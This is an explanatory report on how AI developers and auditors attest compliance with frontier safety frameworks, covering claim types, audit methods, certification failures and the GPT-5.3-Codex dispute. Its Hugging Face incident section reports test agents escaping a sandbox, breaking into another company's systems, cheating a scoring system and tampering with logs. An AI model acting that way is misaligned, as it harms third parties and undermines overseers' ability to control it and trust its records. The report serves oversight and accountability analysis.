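# How AI developers and auditors attest that a safety framework is being followed

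## Safety frameworks and the statements made about them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models. Examples of these risks are help with building a biological weapon, large-scale cyberattacks, and a developer losing control of a model. Developers write and publish their own frameworks, then tell regulators, customers and the public that they are following them, or bring in an outside party to say so. A formal statement that a company met stated requirements is an attestation, whether the company or an outside party makes it.

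Safety frameworks are about three years old. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies agreed around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 to publish frameworks, that four more joined later, and that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

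### What a framework contains

Most frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The developer names a capability that would make severe harm more likely, calls it a threshold, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, the second of three tiers for weapons risks begins where a model can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The safeguards include limits on what users can get out of the model and security to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

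METR compared twelve frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. All twelve had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Much of the remaining text is administrative, which matters just as much to anyone checking compliance. It covers who signs off a release, how staff report an incident and how often the company must publish something.

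Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, gives a good example of that last sort: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is the company's public account of the dangers of its current models and its protections against them. Outsiders can check this commitment against the reports' publication dates.

Few commitments are easy to verify. OpenAI's older and better-known framework is the Preparedness Framework. The version presented in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a system with "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and deciding what is sufficient takes judgement. Frameworks also contain statements that are not commitments. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document, as public goals on which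 it will grade itself, not as hard commitments. It also states that it cannot promise to follow its own recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do.

A statement like "we follow our safety framework" could also be true of one document or version and false of another from the same company. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it addresses some requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices line up with legal requirements in California and Europe, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. By August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL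 Training*.

### Why outsiders need the statements

OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. This may well be true, but the public cannot observe the reviews or count how many models failed, so readers have little besides the company's word to judge whether the procedure is real.

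The people who implement a safety framework know whether the company follows it, but almost nobody else does. Even within the company, directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may not know. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this an information asymmetry in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

Outsiders can lack even basic facts, such as how quickly a company is developing its systems. In 2026 Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) called the findings significant because details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, similarly said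 that most research happens within the laboratories, so observers and policymakers struggle to judge the pace.

California's approach to this problem is called "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. This can work only if those claims are definite enough to verify.

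### The parts of an attestation

An attestation has five parts: someone who makes a claim, the subject of the claim, the criteria (the specific requirements used to judge compliance), someone who checks the claim, and someone who relies on the result. Anthropic's policy provides for an arrangement with all five, in which the company is to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments.

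The claimant in that case is Anthropic, because it says it follows the policy. The subject is the company's conduct over the period, not the behaviour of its models. When a developer simply states on its website that it complies, the statement still has a claimant and a subject but may have no checker.

The criteria are the "main procedural commitments", which Anthropic itself wrote. Unlike a financial auditor, who checks a company's accounts against rules set by someone else, the reviewer of a safety framework mostly checks a company against its own promises. A developer that promised little will therefore comply more easily than one that promised a lot.

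Who should do the checking is still an open question. Homewood and colleagues consider the Big Four accounting firms, model evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, AI auditors, security auditors and law firms. Their most thorough option pairs a Big Four firm with subject experts. They prefer to call these voluntary checks "reviews" rather than "audits", because audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance.

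Customers, governments, the company's own board and developers who build products on its models all rely on the resulting statement. Competitors rely on it too. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies, such as Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk relative to what their rivals have deployed, so one company's account of its safeguards can influence another's decision to release a model. All these readers need to know whatever is material, meaning important enough to change the judgement of someone relying on the statement.

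### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance review checks whether a developer does what its framework says. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, as the developer carries it out, is good enough to control the risk.

Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, to match its safeguards to the result, and to publish both. It tests each model, files the records and publishes on time, and a compliance reviewer who checks the dates and signatures finds nothing wrong. But the test puts each question to the model only once, in plain form, and the model answers badly. A user who asks fifty times and keeps the best answer gets much more help. The developer has therefore released the model with light safeguards based on a result that understated the danger. It fails the adequacy review, although the compliance reviewer was right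 to pass it.

Anthropic disclosed a milder case of weak testing in October 2024, when it listed the instances in which it had fallen short of the letter of its policy during the first year (Anthropic, 2026). In some evaluations, its staff had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. A test without these techniques can miss a dangerous capability, though Anthropic believed the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

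Another item on the list is a round of evaluations that Anthropic finished three days after its three-month deadline. This was a breach, but by the company's account the delay produced better evaluations, because its teams used the time to refine their methods. The company judged that none of the instances on the list posed more than minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a respectable reason, but the same delay would no longer count as a breach. Somebody who read only "in compliance" the following year could not tell whether Anthropic had improved its conduct or loosened its rule.

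Anthropic's current policy separates reviews of compliance from reviews of adequacy. The yearly third-party review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". External reviewers of the Risk Reports assess adequacy. They comment on the strength of the reasoning, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic must arrange an external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the conclusions. It must also arrange one when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, asks for it.

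At least once every 12 months, OpenAI is to assess whether its Frontier Governance Framework is still adequate. As part of the same assessment, it is to draw up a plan to correct any instances it identifies in which it has not adhered to the EU's code of practice. The company commits to completing this assessment itself and does not promise that an outsider will do it.

### Where the statements appear

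As of December 2026, a reader can find statements about safety frameworks in these places:

- System cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests and safeguards for it. A risk report takes in several models at once. In the chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the company sets out its case in eight numbered claims. Its policy also obliges it to report noteworthy departures from the practices it described in the previous report, so there is a compliance statement inside the risk assessment.
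- Publications and filings under California's SB 53. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, describe the law as already governing developers in January 2026. It includes a ban on misleading statements about compliance.
- Publications and filings under the New York and Illinois laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has followed California with a similar framework, which adds a duty to undergo outside audits.
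- Documents under the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the EU AI Act. Signatories have had to reckon with it since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen give August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission.
- Voluntary outside assessments, for which a developer opens its doors without a law that compels it. The White House Accord of September 2026, itself voluntary, also provides for outside auditors.

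METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, was voluntary. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was assessing Anthropic's reasoning about risk, so a reader could not infer from the review whether the company had followed its procedures.

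Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before METR published. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" from METR's wider work on the pace of development at the company, and he accepted that this made the work harder for others to check.

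## Choosing what to attest: the programme or its results

A developer has to decide how much to claim before it drafts a statement about its safety framework. "We follow our framework" could mean that the developer has a framework, that staff used it all year, that nobody broke it, or that its models were safe. These claims need different evidence, and some can be true when others are not.

Northmere, an invented developer, has a framework that requires it to monitor every training run and test run of its frontier models. Monitoring means that software reads a model's reasoning and actions during the run and alerts staff to anything dangerous. In one year, Northmere monitored 1,188 of its 1,200 runs and missed 12, or 1%.

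Northmere could make any of these five claims about its year:

| Claim | What Northmere would state | Verdict on these facts |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | We have adopted and published a safety framework. | True |
| Design | Our procedures, if staff follow them, meet the framework's requirements. | Undecided |
| Operation | Those procedures operated throughout the year. | Undecided |
| Every run | We monitored every run. | False |
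| Risk | We kept the risk of severe harm low. | Undecided |

The adoption, design and operation claims are programme claims, which concern the framework's procedures, while the every-run and risk claims are outcome claims, which concern results. An every-run claim can also be about every model or every release decision, depending on the requirement.

### The evidence for each claim

Adoption is the easiest to check. A reviewer needs the published document, its date and a record that someone with authority approved it. But a company can publish a framework before assigning anyone to carry it out, so adoption is no evidence that workable procedures exist.

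For the design claim, a reviewer reads the internal procedures and asks whether Northmere would meet the requirement if its staff followed them exactly. The reviewer checks, for example, how the monitoring software is attached to a run and who receives an alert overnight, and follows at least one run from start to finish. The 12 missed runs could have occurred under either a sound or a poor design. If the software attaches itself to each run automatically and a few engineers deliberately bypassed it, the design may be sound. If an engineer has to remember to switch it on, the design was poor, even though people remembered 1,188 times.

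A well-designed procedure can still lapse during a year of holidays, deadlines and staff turnover, so evidence for the operation claim has to cover the whole period. It includes monitoring logs, alerts and records of what staff did about them. How good Northmere's 99% is depends on when the twelve misses happened and which runs were missed. Misses scattered over the year suggest a working procedure with occasional slips, whereas twelve in a row during a fortnight when the monitoring system was down would mean that the procedure did not operate throughout the year. Missing twelve routine retests of an old model is also a smaller problem than missing twelve tests of whether a new model can break into computer networks.

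The every-run claim needs a complete list of runs, with a monitoring record for each one. Northmere could take the list from the system that allocates computing time, then look for runs without a matching record. The monitoring software can't supply the list because it has no record of the runs it missed. A reviewer who only samples the runs may miss all 12 unmonitored ones. Finding a single unmonitored run disproves the claim, even if the other 1,199 were monitored well.

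Even if Northmere fixes this and monitors all 1,200 runs the next year, the risk could still be high. The software might fail to recognise a dangerous action, or staff might dismiss a correct alert. The danger might also come from elsewhere, such as a thief who copies the model's weights. To support the risk claim, Northmere would need evidence, much of it expert judgement, about what its models can do, how well its safeguards withstand attack and how likely each route to severe harm is.

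A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company's risk of catastrophe is low. The chance of such a year is 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and 99.9% if the risk is 0.1%, so it does little to distinguish between the two. Assuming the risk stays constant, a company would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that its annual risk is below 1%.

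The risk claim can also be true when the others are false. A developer with no framework might pose little risk in a given year because its models are weak. So although each of the five claims is harder to establish than the one before, establishing the last does not prove the others.

### Where established certificates draw the line

Other industries have dealt with this problem for decades, and their certificates usually cover only programme claims. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. The organisation must assess risks, choose controls, check its own performance and correct problems. An independent certification body audits the management system and, if it conforms, issues a certificate, normally for three years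 with yearly surveillance audits.

The certificate covers an organisation's management system, not the models it builds. Two companies could both hold one even if one company's models were much more dangerous than the other's. The certificate may also cover only part of a company's work, so a reader has to check whether its scope includes frontier research.

Accreditation rules try to keep readers from mistaking a certified management system for a certified product. To be accredited, meaning approved by a national body, a certifier of management systems must follow the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under that standard, a certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that readers could take to mean that the product conforms. The company may state that it has a certified management system if it names the standard and the certifier and does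 not imply that the product is certified. Northmere could therefore announce its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website, but it could not put the mark on a model.

SOC 2 separates the design claim from the operation claim. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and their results.

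If Northmere obtained a Type 1 report dated 31 December, the 12 missed runs might not appear in it. A Type 2 report for the full year should cover how the control operated, and its test results would include any missed runs the auditor found. The auditor could still give a favourable overall opinion. Even a Type 2 report would not support the every-run claim or the risk claim.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI cites SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification as part of its security assurance. ISO 27001 is the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. These are respectable credentials, but a SOC 2 report covers only the system the company describes in it, which could be a customer product and exclude the computers on which researchers test unreleased models.

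### Two failures behind a certificate

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, audited and approved PIP's quality system, an approval that EU medical device rules required before PIP could sell the implants in Europe. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

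A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland after having her implants removed. The EU Court of Justice decided the questions of EU law in February 2017 (case C-219/15). According to the court, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP's premises between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices.

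The court held that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or go through business records. But it did have to stay alert and, once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

The eight visits provided evidence about a programme, but patients cared about what was in the implants, and a certifier could examine the quality system for ten years without finding that out. A reviewer of an AI developer could make the same mistake by reading the monitoring policy and interviewing the people who wrote it, but never asking for the list of runs.

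Certification failed in a different way at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi. In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certifier, certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, so the factory's managers may not have been to blame for the fire starting, but workers needed a way out regardless of how it started.

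At PIP, one could at least say that the audit covered the quality system while the fraud concerned the product. At Ali Enterprises, the programme claim itself was doubtful, because SA8000 requires a safe and healthy workplace and an inspector can see bars on a window. A programme claim is not reliable just because it is narrow, and someone still has to inspect the building to check it.

### The Hugging Face incident

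In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with computer tools, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a model that the company had never intended to release drove most of the activity. The company had reduced its safeguards for the tests to measure what the models could do.

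OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates agents' first unauthorised internet access to 26 May at the latest. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to a cyber test, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

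METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a post of the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and in some attempts they tampered with logs. This should worry anyone who attests to such tests, because the evidence for the operation and every-run claims is largely logs.

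OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) did not require the company to monitor every internal test run. It required OpenAI to sufficiently minimise risks during development only for models at the Critical level, its highest. For models at High, one level down, it required security controls, including isolated workloads and round-the-clock monitoring of security logs. For models with High cyber capability, it also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include tests. An appendix lists an AI monitor that supervises agents as one possible safeguard, but OpenAI presented the appendix as examples, not a checklist.

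OpenAI's public description sounded more comprehensive. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published two days after that first unauthorised access, stated: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and egress means outgoing connections. The company also described its environments as continuously monitored. A lawyer could defend both statements, since the default settings did restrict connections and the company did have security monitoring. But most readers would probably have taken them to mean that a model under test could not get onto the internet for days without anyone stopping it. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, as CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

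The adoption claim was true of both OpenAI frameworks. However, the risk procedures in the Frontier Governance Framework applied to internal models only "in some cases", so it is unclear how far they covered the main model in the incident.

Whether the design claim holds depends on the requirement a reviewer judges it against. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. The gap in monitoring, however, was a choice. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Its monitors for reading models' reasoning did not run on the tests in the incident. A reviewer could have found this design consistent with the Preparedness Framework, even though it did not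 cover a group of cyber tests.

Monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail, so the monitors it had in July might have done less well.

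The evidence on operation is mixed. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its frontier training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents. Its security tools raised alerts in June and early July, and people responded. But the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the agents' unauthorised communication or understand its significance. A reviewer with a checklist could have passed the handling of the 27 June alert, since a tool raised it and staff investigated promptly, even though the run continued.

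A claim that every run was monitored, or that every run was contained, would have been false. But the August documents do not establish that OpenAI broke its framework on monitoring, because the framework did not require every run to be monitored. This is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on compliance statements, because Northmere broke its own rule by missing 12 of 1,200 runs, while OpenAI may have broken no monitoring rule even though it left out the tests that led to a real attack.

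Even the risk claim is hard to assess, because risk concerns what could have happened as well as what did. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Nothing in the August reports comes near either threshold, so OpenAI could correctly say that no severe harm occurred. But the company itself called the incident a "warning shot", and agents that can break into another company's systems against their operator's intentions are strong evidence that the risk was higher than OpenAI had believed.

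After the incident, OpenAI adopted a rule much more like Northmere's. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could therefore claim that it monitors every run the rule covers, and a single unmonitored run would disprove the claim. In November, OpenAI made a weaker claim about deployment, stating that it monitors frontier models in "most" settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. One unmonitored internal deployment with tools would make that statement false, but an unmonitored deployment to customers might not.

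A second incident, in September, showed the limits of universal monitoring. A model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. The company could have truthfully claimed that it monitored the run, but not that it contained the model.

### Which claim to ask for

The advantage of programme claims is that a reviewer can check them. The developer controls its own procedures, most of the evidence already exists, and a review can reach a conclusion in weeks. When the reviewer finds a problem, the company knows what to fix. Developers are also more willing to accept this kind of review. Anthropic has committed to commissioning one, and so has G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, according to Homewood and colleagues.

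A developer that writes its own procedures can satisfy a programme claim and still fail to prevent harm. PIP's certifier checked a quality system while the company sold the wrong silicone. OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but the agents escaped from somewhere else.

Claims about outcomes address what people care about. Hugging Face could tell that something had gone wrong without reading the Preparedness Framework. Fifteen state attorneys general also judged OpenAI by the result. In a letter described in the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that it could test safely and responsibly. A developer cannot meet that demand just by showing that its staff completed the required paperwork.

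However, nobody can guarantee that a frontier model will cause no severe harm. OpenAI's sandbox failed because of flaws the company did not know about, and no audit of its records would have listed them. Developers that promise low risk, and auditors who sign such promises, will either hedge until the promise means little or claim more than they know. Outcomes also depend partly on luck. A careless developer may have a year without incidents while a careful one has an incident and discloses it, so a reader who looks only at outcomes would wrongly favour the careless developer.

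An every-run claim is about results, but it avoids some of these difficulties because a company with complete records can check it by counting. OpenAI has moved in this direction and wants the law to do the same. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company asked California in August to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. It had lobbied against the same law a year earlier.

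The main objection is cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect large companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections may be necessary. A strict every-run rule could also encourage developers to promise less. Northmere could stop its 12 misses from counting as violations by changing "every run" to "most runs", without improving safety.

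The operation claim seems the right minimum to ask of a developer. A framework that exists only on paper protects nobody, and a design that nobody has tried for a year may not work. Where the framework uses the word "every", the developer should also give the count, because "1,188 out of 1,200" is more informative than "compliant" or "non-compliant". The risk claim instead needs a written argument that outside experts can examine and dispute. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are arguments of this kind, and Anthropic's Risk Reports serve a similar purpose.

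For Northmere, this means claiming that its monitoring operated through the year only if the evidence supports it, and disclosing the 12 exceptions either way. A reader should then ask what those 12 runs were, because the 99% offers little reassurance if all of them were cyber tests of the newest model.

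## Turning a framework's text into requirements that can be checked

Northmere's 12 missed runs were violations only because its framework specified "every run". If the wording had been "where appropriate", no number of missed runs would clearly have violated it. Vague text makes a compliance claim equally vague, so before the review someone has to go through the framework and identify which sentences are definite enough for the company to violate.

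### Duties, intentions and descriptions

Framework sentences come in roughly four kinds. A firm duty always applies. A conditional duty applies once something happens, usually when a model reaches a threshold. An intention is something the company hopes, expects or reserves the right to do, and a description is a statement of how things already work. These examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory:

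| What the developer wrote | Kind | How the developer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Firm duty | By letting seven months pass without one |
| OpenAI "will periodically review the latest research" on certain emerging risks | Firm duty | Only by never doing it, since there is no deadline |
| OpenAI will halt development if a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards | Conditional duty | By carrying on regardless |
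| Anthropic "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions | Intention | It could not |
| Google DeepMind expects its security measures "to evolve substantially" | Intention | It could not |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees its framework | Description | It could not, but the sentence could be untrue |

Homewood and colleagues quote the two intentions, both from 2025 documents, as examples of wording that companies could make more specific. Anthropic could list the conditions under which it must consult experts. Google DeepMind could name the sources it will rely on for new security information, explain how it will choose which measures to adopt, and make someone responsible for adopting them.

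Conditional duties are the hardest to turn into checkable requirements, because someone has to decide whether the condition holds. Google, for example, promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher describes one such case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. That looks like a material increase, but Google had set no numerical threshold for "material". A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.

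Even a numeric limit can leave room for dispute about which models it covers. xAI's framework barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week after publishing the framework, the company released a coding model with a rate of 71.9% and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a more careful threshold. A model crosses it when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two reviewers who agreed on the challenges could run that test and get much the same answer. But METR also included "best-effort" training to make the model refuse harmful requests, and it is hard to see how anyone would prove that a company had not made its best effort.

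### Three ways to assess a commitment

Of the methods that Homewood and colleagues describe, grading each commitment as written takes the fewest resources. The reviewer takes a commitment, such as a promise to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities, and marks it pass, fail or perhaps "partially compliant". Readers can follow the result easily because each grade corresponds to a sentence in the published framework. But if a commitment is vague, its grade will be too, and two reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. The company also learns little about what to fix.

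Alternatively, the company can turn each commitment into controls, which are specific procedures that a reviewer can check. It starts from an objective, a concrete result that has to hold if the company is to keep its commitment. In a mock example, Homewood and colleagues take the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. They give it five controls, each of which the reviewer marks yes or no:

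- Two named team members monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model, the account of how the model could cause harm, every quarter.
- Staff hold a meeting about the safety case after each release.

A reviewer could easily find out whether a meeting took place, but would have to redo much of the analysis to tell whether the safety case was still accurate. The controls also make sense as a set, because if the safety case went out of date, an incident, a complaint or the quarterly review would probably reveal this, and two people would be responsible for dealing with it. Still, the company could pass all five checks with a safety case that was wrong. The two monitors might be too busy to read it, or the quarterly review might miss a new kind of attack.

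Controls are familiar to auditors in finance and technology, and every "no" identifies something to fix. However, they cost more to set up, and rigid ones can make it harder for a company to respond to new risks. The company, or a firm it hires, also has a conflict of interest because it writes the controls before the review. It can include controls already in place, and it could choose only those it expects to pass. The reviewer should therefore check that the controls cover the whole commitment before testing a random selection.

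The last option is to rate the maturity of the company's processes, from level 1 ("reactive") to level 5 ("optimized"). Homewood and colleagues apply this to a commitment to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At level 1, the company makes few or no forecasts. At level 2, it makes them on a regular cycle, and at level 3, it follows a complete written process and uses the forecasts in its decisions. At level 5, it consistently forecasts as well as the best human forecasters. The company sets a target level, often 3, and complies if it reaches that level. This method suits complicated work and encourages steady improvement, but it is expensive, it can draw attention away from simple one-off fixes, and companies rarely use it to assess compliance.

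The choice of method can change the verdict. If Northmere's promise to monitor every run is graded as written, Northmere failed or at best partially complied. Under a set of five controls, it might pass four and fail one, perhaps because nobody compared the list of runs with the monitoring records each week. On a maturity scale, a documented process that works 99% of the time could well reach level 3, which would make Northmere compliant. A developer that sees its results before choosing a method can choose the one that gives the verdict it wants.

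When a framework makes a promise about "every" run, using controls and counting the misses seems best. Homewood and colleagues also suggest controls for the two more demanding kinds of review they outline, and grading against the text as written only for the minimal kind.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what one row of a table required. On 5 February the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company applied the High classification as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was less guarded, calling it "our first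 model that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and bans misleading statements about compliance. The group said that a High cyber rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. The company replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

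OpenAI had raised the issue itself in a note in the system card. It wrote that it had recently realised the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggered these safeguards for internal deployment. It had meant to require them only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

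The disputed text is in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI set out its thresholds in a table with columns for the capability, the risks it creates, and "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". In the row for High cyber capability, one of the four items in the safeguards column requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, with no mention of autonomy. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the risks column, where OpenAI explains that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

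The critics read the capability column as the condition, the safeguards column as the duty, and the risk column as an explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Most people would probably read a table this way, and this reading fits how OpenAI drafted the list. The company limited the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. It stated both limits in the items themselves, where it could also have stated a limit based on autonomy.

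OpenAI's reading relies more on the heading "risk-specific". If each safeguard addresses a particular risk, the safeguards against misalignment must address the one risk in the row that involves a model evading OpenAI's control, which the company had tied to long-range autonomy. Requiring protection against a danger that the model could not pose would serve little purpose.

This reading is coherent, but another table in the same framework counts against it. In that table, OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category. If the cyber row also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that rule. The critics' reading seems stronger because it gives each table a distinct purpose.

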